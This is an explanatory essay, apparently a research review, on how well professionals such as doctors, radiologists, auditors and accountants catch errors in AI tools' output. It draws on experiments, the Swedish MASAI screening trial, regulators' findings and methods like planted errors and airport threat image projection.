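
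The trial shows that the course didn't fully protect doctors from flawed AI recommendations, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the doctors who received flawed recommendations might have done better or worse with none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases using a newer version of ChatGPT, whose advice again contained serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

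This result is better than those for general warnings, perhaps because the colours told doctors which recommendations to doubt. However, the ratings came from three other language models, which may easily detect errors planted by a researcher but miss natural ones, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. If all four models made the same mistake, the doctor would see a green light.

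### Radiologists and missing flags

Radiologists have used detection software for much longer than most professionals have used chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with help from what they thought was a new AI system. The system was right about the first ten mammograms, which gave them a reason to trust it, and then wrong about 12 of the next 40.

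| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI was wrong. That group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The AI was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. As in the doctors' trial, nobody worked unaided, so we don't know how much of the drop the bad suggestions caused.

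Dratsch proposed safeguards that included making users feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu's later experiment gives some reason to doubt that this helps, since doctors did no better when told they bore full responsibility.

A newer study does include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten professional mammogram readers read 60 cases alone, then read cases again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. Working alone, the typical reader caught 71% of these cancers, or about ten. With the tool, the typical reader caught 39%, or five or six. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less when using the tool.

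False flags did much less damage. In another 14 cases, all cancer-free, the tool marked something as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, up from 21% without it. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The tool had put three marks on the image with scores of 35% or less, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

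The missed cancers are direct evidence that people treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. They also complicate the result with the teachers, who deferred to the AI when it was strict, because the readers' deference did the most harm when the AI flagged nothing. An audit firm therefore can't assume that its staff will be suspicious of a lenient tool.

The study was a small pilot, and everyone used the AI in the second round, so the readers' performance might have changed for other reasons. But it is hard to think of one that would make them miss nearly half of the cancers they had found before.

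An AI's false flags can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience may protect better against a false flag than against a missing one, because a false flag gives an expert something specific to reject.

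### Auditors who discount good advice

Experiments with auditors have mostly tested whether they use good AI advice, rather than whether they catch AI errors. Auditors often don't use good advice enough.

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied how auditors respond when AI evidence contradicts a client's estimate. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the set-up. The participants were 170 audit seniors, and the client was a bank that had estimated its loan losses. Evidence from the audit firm suggested that the estimate was too low, which would overstate the bank's profit. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups read the same description of how accurate and reliable the evidence was.

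Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the bank's figure when the evidence came from AI, mainly when the bank had based its estimate on detailed market data rather than its loan officers' judgement. The data made the figure look objective, although the bank had selected the data itself. Auditors seem to have found it easier to dismiss contrary evidence from AI when the bank's figure looked well supported.

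Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What’s Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that many experienced auditors may protect their self-esteem by discounting advice that relies on AI. Firms now praise expertise in data and AI, which these auditors consider their weak point.

To test this, they asked experienced auditors in the Netherlands to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. The auditors then assessed a discount rate, which a company uses to work out what future income is worth today. At a rate of 8%, £10 million due in ten years is worth £4.6 million today, but at 6% it is worth £5.6 million. In the case, management had chosen an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist always pointed this out. The only detail of the case that varied was how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

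*How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports that auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and also thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skill didn't do this. In a second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute as a neutral comparison. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

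In both studies, discounting the AI's advice favoured management, because auditors who doubted the AI were more willing to accept a figure that made the company look better. Discounting the advice can look like professional scepticism, but doubting a tool is useful only if the auditor is at least as sceptical of the alternative.

The proposed remedy still needs to be tested with bad advice, to see whether confident auditors would accept more of that too. The specialist's advice in these experiments was always good, so anything that made auditors accept more of it looked like an improvement. Firms need reviewers who accept sound output and reject unsound output, as the people with rewards and feedback did in the puzzle experiment. The researchers also suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which is harmless but seems unlikely to change much by itself.

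Research by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), suggests that the way a firm describes an AI's ability to adapt also influences how much people rely on it.

None of this shows how many errors auditors catch in the output of generative AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on a related question. Auditors would either do a loan-loss task themselves or have generative AI do it. The researchers predict that using AI will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement on the next task. The proposal contains no results. The experiments would measure this side effect rather than how many AI errors auditors catch, because the AI can complete the chosen task without human help.

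People may accept bad AI answers in some settings and reject good ones in others partly because each can be the easy option. Someone stuck on a puzzle may find it easiest to take the chatbot's answer. An auditor whose AI system contradicts a client can avoid an argument with the client by finding fault with the AI. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two situations directly, but it would explain why telling everyone to trust AI less, or more, isn't a good general policy.

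### Why rare errors are easier to miss

All the experiments with planted errors have something unrealistic in common, which is that the AI is wrong very often.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Teachers (one mark each) | 100% |
| Puzzles | About 50% |
| Doctors with flawed recommendations | 50% |
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | 24% |
| Mammograms, reported by AuntMinnie | 47% |

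Researchers include many errors because, if only 1% of outputs were wrong, each participant would have to review hundreds of them to produce useful data. But people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, as the students who sorted images of blood cells did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and researchers have to consider it when they design studies. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined how radiologists would respond to a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

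Part of the effect is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose something strikes a reviewer as odd in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, the suspicion is correct 77% of the time and worth following up. If only 2% are wrong, it is correct just 14% of the time. After enough false alarms, the reviewer will start to ignore anything that isn't blatant and will miss subtler errors. The reviewer may also stop looking sooner, since a quick look has almost always been enough.

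As models improve, their errors become rarer, so reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of them. This doesn't usually make the better model more dangerous. Suppose a firm's old tool gets 10% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, they catch 70 errors and miss 30. A new tool gets 2% wrong and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, so they catch 8 and miss 12. Even if nobody reviewed the new tool's output, it would leave 20 errors, fewer than the 30 that reviewers missed with the old one.

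If it assumes that reviewers still catch 70% of errors, it will expect 6 to get through when the real number is 12. It is also paying for 1,000 reviews to catch 8 errors, when the same number of reviews used to catch 70.

The size of the drop in this example is invented. The laboratory results on cells and other images come from tasks where people look at many pictures quickly. An auditor who compares a figure with an invoice has less room to shift their standards, because the numbers either match or don't. The effect is probably stronger when a reviewer reads a summary and waits for something to seem wrong.

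### Can review make a good model's output worse?

If a model is more accurate than the person checking it, that person may change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong. Reviewers correct half of the errors but also introduce errors into 4% of the 950 correct outputs. They remove 25 errors and add 38, so the firm ends up with 63 errors instead of 50.

Review improves accuracy only if

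e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and s is the share of right outputs that they spoil. As the model improves, e falls and the condition gets harder to meet. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct half of those, they can afford to spoil only about 1% of the good ones.

The people solving puzzles would not have improved on a good model's answers by overriding them. When they consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Even if they had corrected every wrong answer they rejected, overriding the chatbot would have improved accuracy only if it was wrong more than about 27% of the time. With rewards and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%.

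A broader 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That is a demanding comparison, because a person can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI alone.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked at why this happens with professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's view and their own as independent. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgments. The 2023 version concluded that, unless radiologists can stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to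 a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

This is a serious objection to the common kind of review in which someone reads the output and decides whether they agree. For a task that AI does better than people, a firm may get better results by testing the tool thoroughly instead of reviewing individual outputs, as the FRC's imaginary firm did with its contract classifications.

But Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists did better when they had contextual information about the case that the AI didn't have. This supports the kind of checking that auditors are supposed to do. A reviewer who obtains the carrier's delivery record has information that the tool lacks. A firm can also keep s low by requiring reviewers to point to a document before they change anything, so that doubt alone leads them to look again rather than change the answer.

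Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although an unnecessary test usually does much less harm than a missed misstatement. A review that adds 38 unnecessary tests and catches 25 misstatements could be well worth doing.

### What carries over to professional work

Most participants in these experiments had about an hour and little to lose. Professionals have more time, more documents and a legal duty to get things right, so they may do better.

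More time doesn't guarantee more checking. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no limit. Those with the time limit did worse at the puzzles and were less likely to replace a wrong answer from the chatbot with the right one. But those with no limit, who had time to work through the puzzle again, still accepted 75% of the wrong answers they read, about the same as the 72% among people with the limit.

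Access to evidence has a similar limit. The teachers had everything they needed on the page, and the doctors could consult ordinary references. Auditors have one advantage over the doctors, because a bank statement can settle what a payment was more conclusively than a reference book can settle a diagnosis. This helps most with facts, but no document contains the answer for estimates such as future loan losses, so there the auditor is in much the same position as the doctor.

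Professionals also use a tool for months, while most participants used theirs for the first time during the experiment. Over months, professionals might learn where the tool tends to fail, or they might see it succeed so often that they stop checking. The experiments were too short to show which happens. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's natural ones, so the exact catch rates shouldn't be used to predict how an audit team will perform. Some of the experiments used models that are now old, but this matters less because the researchers chose the errors themselves and measured how people responded to them.

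Liability is the hardest difference to assess. People respond to consequences, since they rejected twice as many wrong answers when offered 20 cents, a lottery ticket and immediate feedback. An auditor has much more than 20 cents at stake but gets far worse feedback. If a wrong AI output gets into the file and nobody challenges the accounts, the auditor who accepted it may never find out.

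## Evidence from audits and other work in live use

Nobody plants errors in a real audit, so it is much harder to tell how well a review works.

Most evidence from live use is therefore about easier questions, such as whether firms that use AI do better work or whether people say they check its output. This evidence doesn't show whether the checking catches errors. A firm with a good tool may do better work even if its review is useless, and people can check carefully and still miss errors.

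### Audit firms that hired AI specialists

The largest studies of AI and audit quality use data from the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed. At that time, audit firms used AI mainly to look for unusual transactions, match orders to invoices and pull information out of contracts.

Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied 36 large American audit firms. They couldn't see which audits had used AI, so they searched the CVs of more than 310,000 employees for AI work and calculated each firm's share of AI workers. They also looked at how often the firms' clients restated their accounts, or corrected figures already published. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed something.

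Clients restated their accounts less often when their auditor's share of AI workers had grown faster over the previous three years. Growth one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. Judging by the equation, the 5% appears to mean five percentage points, which would be a large effect, since about 14% of clients restated.

But one standard deviation was only 0.07% of the workforce, or about 35 people in a firm of 50,000. So few people could make a difference if they built tools that everyone used, and audit partners told Fedyk and colleagues that firms did develop their tools centrally. Hiring AI specialists may also be a sign of a well-run firm that would have improved anyway. The researchers found that neither growth in other technical staff nor AI hiring by clients explained the result. This makes general enthusiasm for technology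 a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out good management.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, Law and Shen (2024) used similar data for 648 individual offices. They treated an office as using AI once it hired its first AI employee, and compared its clients' audits with those at offices with no AI employees.

One measure was the accuracy of "going concern" opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive the coming year. A warning counted as a false alarm if the company didn't go bankrupt within 12 months, and a bankruptcy without a warning counted as a miss.

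| Outcome | Change linked to AI hiring, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Going concern: false alarms | −0.6 |
| Going concern: missed bankruptcies | 0.0 |
| All restatements | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Severe restatements | −1.2 |
| Restatements involving the US securities regulator | −1.0 |

Going concern errors averaged 1.8%, so the fall of 0.6 percentage points cut them by about a third. All of the fall came from fewer false alarms, which are warnings about companies that then survived. Such a warning isn't always a mistake, because the company may have been in real danger until a lender stepped in.

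Restatements as a whole didn't fall, which conflicts with the earlier study, but severe ones did. The estimates are imprecise, though. The estimated fall in restatements involving the regulator is 125% of their average rate, and a rate can't fall by more than 100%.

The two studies also disagree about jobs. Fedyk and colleagues found that firms investing in AI later employed fewer accountants, with the decline mainly among juniors, while Law and Shen found 4.3% more auditor jobs at offices that hired AI staff. Audit quality is harder to measure than the number of employees, so we should be cautious about the studies' estimates of it.

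Neither study can separate the accuracy of the tool from the effect of human review. Suppose one firm's tool gets 10% of items wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, leaving 4% of items wrong. If another firm's tool gets 4% wrong and its reviewers catch nothing, both firms have the same final error rate. The improvement could also have come from auditors having more time for difficult areas, which partners in both studies said AI gave them.

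### Accountants using generative AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied newer tools by surveying 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025 and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software. The work they examined was mostly bookkeeping. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that generative AI had barely affected more complex areas such as audit.

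Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, according to the paper extracts in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Heavy users spent about three and a half hours less on data entry in a 40-hour week. AI users finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers had 12% more categories.

Choi and Xie treat the faster accounts and the extra categories as improvements in quality. Both are useful to a manager, but neither shows that the entries are right. Suppose a bookkeeper used to record £10,000 of staff costs under one heading. If the AI splits the sum into bonuses, benefits and meals but puts £2,000 under the wrong heading, the ledger becomes more detailed but less accurate.

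The accountants who used AI may also have differed from the others to begin with. Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the public registration of their research plan, acknowledges that the firms had chosen to use AI. Choi and Xie therefore planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, only some of whom would get AI help. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The pilot is better evidence that the AI helps, but it doesn't show how much the accountants' checking added.

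The software gives a confidence score with each suggestion. In the field data, experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Less experienced accountants sometimes relied on the AI even then, or made too little use of its good suggestions, according to Choi and Xie's comments in CFO Dive.

Experienced accountants also chose more carefully what to give the AI. They used it more than others did for categorising transactions but less for accruals, which record income and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when cash is paid or received. Keeping harder work away from the AI is also a form of control, and it takes no reviewing time.

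MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes the researchers as saying that accountants still tended to follow the AI's suggestions for uncertain transactions. Experience made them more likely to intervene, but those with less experience may rarely have done so.

An intervention also isn't necessarily a correction, and a low confidence score can't draw attention to mistakes that the software reports with high confidence. In Ahuja's tests of financial document work, the models' stated confidence was almost no help in finding errors in summaries. If accounting software gets a transaction wrong but gives it a high score, a senior accountant who relies on the score will miss the mistake just as a junior would.

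### A German tool for management reports

Along with their accounts, many German companies publish a management report, which describes the business and its prospects. Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel (2026) surveyed experienced auditors at one of Germany's Big Four firms about an AI tool for auditing these reports.

Auditors traditionally did this with a checklist. According to the University of Hamburg, the tool finds the relevant passages and links each to the legal requirement it relates to, and the auditor then reviews its suggestions. It also looks for calculation errors, highlights changes between versions and lets a second person review the work.

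The links run in both directions, which should help auditors find omissions. An auditor can start from a legal requirement and see which passage is supposed to meet it, so a requirement with no passage stands out. An ordinary summary doesn't list what it should contain. However, the tool could link a requirement to a vague sentence that doesn't meet it, which would hide the gap until somebody read the sentence.

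The auditors generally liked the tool and thought it could improve quality and efficiency, especially in standardised tasks. They saw less use for it in judging nuances of language or statements about strategy. Their opinions varied with their position, experience and involvement in the firm's digital projects. Some worried about relying on the tool too much or losing their skills.

These are auditors' impressions, all from one firm, and nobody compared them with the errors they caught or missed. People's opinion of a tool may not reflect how well they check its output. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

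### What people say about checking

Surveys of how often people check AI output seem to contradict one another, partly because they ask different things.

In a poll of auditors by Caseware, which sells audit software, 64% said that professionals should always validate AI outputs they rely on for professional conclusions. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* also reports that 88% saw at least some risk to professional judgement. The 64% figure measures opinion about what people should do, and it is surprisingly low for a profession that must base its conclusions on evidence, although some of the other respondents may have been thinking of tools their firm had already tested.

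The same auditors generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for a few tasks, such as summarising information. Even summarising may be risky for beginners, because they may not know what a summary should contain.

TechRadar's *Crunch time* cites two surveys of workers in general. In a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, two-thirds of workers reportedly did not evaluate AI outputs for accuracy. In research by Glean, which sells workplace AI, 77% of UK workers had to correct AI-generated work in a single month. If both figures applied to the same people, at least 44% of them would have corrected AI work while being counted as not evaluating it. Most likely, many people check some outputs but not others, which a yes-or-no figure doesn't show.

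| Survey | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Caseware, auditors | 64% say professionals should always validate outputs they rely on | An opinion about good practice |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, workers | Two-thirds do not evaluate outputs for accuracy | Workers' accounts of their own habits |
| Glean, UK workers | 77% corrected AI work in one month | Errors that people noticed |
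| McKinsey, people at organisations using generative AI | 27% say employees review all AI content before use | Beliefs about colleagues |

None of these surveys counts the errors people missed. A worker who corrected one mistake in a month could have overlooked none or 20.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) report in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* that 22 of the 63 users of an AI system for literature reviews, about a third, said they had high trust in its summaries and reports without further checking. They said this even though the system had compulsory checkpoints where users had to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report.

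People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more. This modest connection makes sense because checking takes up some of the time saved. Researchers were not detectably more cautious than the other participants. However, participants in the study, held in October and November 2025, each used the system for only about 15 minutes, so nobody completed a real review. Someone might give a trusting answer in a questionnaire but be much more careful when publishing under their own name.

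In Choi and Xie's survey, 62% of accountants said they were concerned about AI errors, yet accountants in the transaction data tended to accept the AI's uncertain suggestions. The two groups weren't identical, so this doesn't prove that anyone acted against their own stated concerns, but it suggests that concern about errors doesn't necessarily lead accountants to check for them.

Records from other fields give a similar impression. Most of the police departments whose records The Washington Post could assess had arrested people based on face-recognition matches that officers had not corroborated, usually against the departments' own policies. If the Post had only asked whether officers were required to corroborate matches, most of these departments could truthfully have said yes.

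The most useful study of professional work would compare what people say with the documents they open. Researchers have begun to study accountancy firms from the inside. *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*, from the University of Manchester, describes in-depth research with one firm, Beever Struthers, on how far AI should influence professional judgement.

### Breast screening in Sweden

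The best evidence on how people and AI perform together in live use comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could help them decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. The software gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist read each mammogram in this group, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10, the highest risk score.

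*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, or within two years of the last screening.

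| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers than in standard screening while doing 44% fewer readings, and hardly any more healthy women had to come back for tests. They found one cancer for about every 180 readings, compared with one for every 420 in standard screening.

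Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises the fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

The last row of the table shows the catch rate, which is the share of eventually diagnosed cancers that screening found. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 of 355 in the standard group.

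Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but 65 more were found in the group with AI support. Chance may explain some of the gap, and some women in the standard group probably have cancers that are still undetected. Some of the extra cancers found with AI support might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

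A measured catch rate is too high whenever some errors remain undiscovered. If the standard group actually had 420 cancers too, its screening caught 62% of them, not 73.8%.

### Did the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

MASAI tested the combined work of the AI and the radiologists, so its results don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. To find that out, the researchers would have to count how many of the cancers that the AI had scored low were still found by a radiologist.

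The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of how often this situation arises. It looked back at mammograms from women whose cancers were already known. An older version of the software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rules, the mammograms showing the remaining cancers would have had only one reader. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found at screening. A second opinion is therefore valuable, because the software and the radiologists each detected some cancers that the other missed.

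An AI tool can improve screening overall even if it makes radiologists worse at catching the cancers it misses. The good results in Sweden are therefore compatible with the smaller experiment, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too. Suppose a tool marks 87 of 100 cancers. If readers' catch rate on the other 13 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in that experiment, they miss about four more cancers. If the marks raise their catch rate on the 87 from 74% to 85%, they catch nearly ten more.

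An audit firm could be in the same position. Its audits might get better after it introduces a tool because the tool's good flags make up for weaker review by staff, and partners might wrongly conclude that staff are reviewing the output well.

### Why audit has no equivalent trial

MASAI could answer its questions because it assigned AI support at random, followed everyone for two years and used an outcome that didn't depend on the first reader's opinion. A tumour that a radiologist misses will often grow until somebody notices it.

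A misstatement in a company's accounts may never come to light. If a company counts a £180,000 January sale in December, one year's revenue is too high and the next year's is too low, but the two-year total is correct, so nothing later draws attention to the mistake. A restatement happens only if somebody discovers the error and the company corrects it publicly. Fewer restatements can therefore mean that auditors are catching more errors before publication, or that people are finding fewer afterwards.

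Audit firms also choose which clients to accept, which tools to use and who does the review. A firm may try a new tool first on a client with tidy records, where there are few errors to miss. Random assignment would solve this problem, but a trial that used restatements to measure review quality would have to be very large. About 3% of the companies in Fedyk and colleagues' data had a material restatement. If a better review cut that to 2.4%, researchers would need about 11,400 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Law and Shen's restatement figures cover only 14,479 sets of annual accounts from seven years.

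Even the MASAI trial needed its full sample to show a clear difference in cancer detection. An interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, but the researchers couldn't quite rule out chance.

A clear outcome helps only if someone compares it with what the tool predicted. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors find out which patients develop sepsis, but routine use hadn't revealed how poor the predictions were. In an outside evaluation, the software scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

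Audit firms could learn something about their reviews without waiting for restatements, by randomly varying how staff review AI outputs and having someone else work through the same documents independently. But they would first have to start measuring, and the AFM found that firms weren't monitoring the effects of their tools.

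## Measuring what a firm's own checks catch

In December 2025 the AFM reported that audit firms lack structured monitoring of how staff use their tools and how the tools affect audit quality, so misuse and technical errors may go unnoticed. Firms had detailed usage data for 20% of tools, only an estimate of how many audits used them for 74%, and no information for the other 6%.

The UK's regulator, the FRC, had found a similar gap six months earlier. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools and what they do once the tools are in use. None of the six formally measured the effect of their tools on audit quality. When they monitored tools, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically so that they could manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, so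 some firms may have improved since then.

A firm could meet every target for AI usage even if its auditors approved all the output without reading it. One Dutch firm has a better measure than usage. Its dashboard shows a board member the significant outliers that a tool identified and what the auditor did about them. This would reveal auditors who ignore those outliers, but not errors that nobody noticed.

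To calculate a catch rate, a firm needs to estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. It can count how often reviewers change outputs, plant errors and see how many reviewers find, have someone redo a sample of the work, or record errors found later, but each of these methods can be misleading.

### How often reviewers change an output

The change rate, or the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest measure to collect because software can log it automatically. But the same rate, such as 20 changes in 1,000 outputs, can result from very different situations.

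| | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 22 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Perfect tool, overzealous reviewers | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The change rate is 2% in every row. A partner who sees only that figure can't tell whether the tool is good or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

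Excluding style changes makes the change rate a slightly better measure, since someone can reword a whole summary without checking any facts. Setting a target for the rate would make it less reliable, because reviewers could meet the target with harmless edits.

Changes in the rate are still worth investigating. If it halves just after an update, the tool may have improved, but the same drop in the busiest month of the year, with no change to the tool, probably means the reviewers are rushing.

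### How many planted errors reviewers find

A firm can plant errors in its own AI outputs, as researchers do in experiments. It changes a figure in an AI-written summary or deletes a clause, keeps a secret record of the change and sees whether the reviewer notices.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. With only 50 errors, the result depends partly on luck. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true catch rate in that range. If the firm planted 200 errors and reviewers caught 140, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

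The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 21 real errors over the same period, and they catch real errors as often as planted ones, there were about 30 real errors in total (21 / 0.7), and they missed about nine. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give a range of five to 16 missed errors.

Fifty planted errors are far too few to judge individual reviewers. If ten people review the work, each sees about five errors. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% has a 16% chance of finding two or fewer. Among ten equally good reviewers, there is an 83% chance that at least one will do that badly. The lowest score would therefore mostly reflect bad luck, which makes it a poor basis for choosing whom to retrain.

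### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have in effect been planting errors for more than 25 years. In a technique called threat image projection, their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag.

In 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw airport screening in the US, began rolling out a system at large airports that shows screeners images of fictional threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how it works. A screener who spots a threat presses a button, and the machine shows whether the image is fictional. If the screener misses a fictional threat, the conveyor belt stops and the machine displays an instruction to search the bag. The system records each screener's responses.

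One early version closely resembled checking AI flags. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, planned a trial for a scanner that raised an alarm when it detected a possible explosive. A screener then had to decide whether the threat was real. The FAA wanted to know whether planted images would make screeners better at resolving these alarms. Bags in which the scanner detected nothing were cleared without a screener's review, so a test of alarm handling couldn't show how many threats the scanner had missed. Similarly, an audit firm that plants errors only in flagged items can't measure how many errors the AI fails to flag.

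The best evidence that scores on planted images predict how well screeners catch real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

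Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. Scores on planted images are better for comparing screeners or tracking performance over time than for estimating how many threats get through.

Even a rough comparison of screeners takes a lot of data. At first, each screener had to see about 93 planted images in six months for the scores to be reliable enough. By the end of the study, the number had risen to 189, because most screeners scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues recommend more reliable scores for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching their recommended minimum by the end of the study took 324 images, which fewer than one in five screeners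 had seen. Reaching the level they consider ideal took 728, which no screener had seen. Scores may have risen because the screeners became more skilled, or because they had started to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year but left most of them unchanged.

### Does planting make people better at finding errors?

Planted threats might also improve detection directly, because they make threats less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students searching for a letter T among similar shapes. The letter appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, students missed fewer of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

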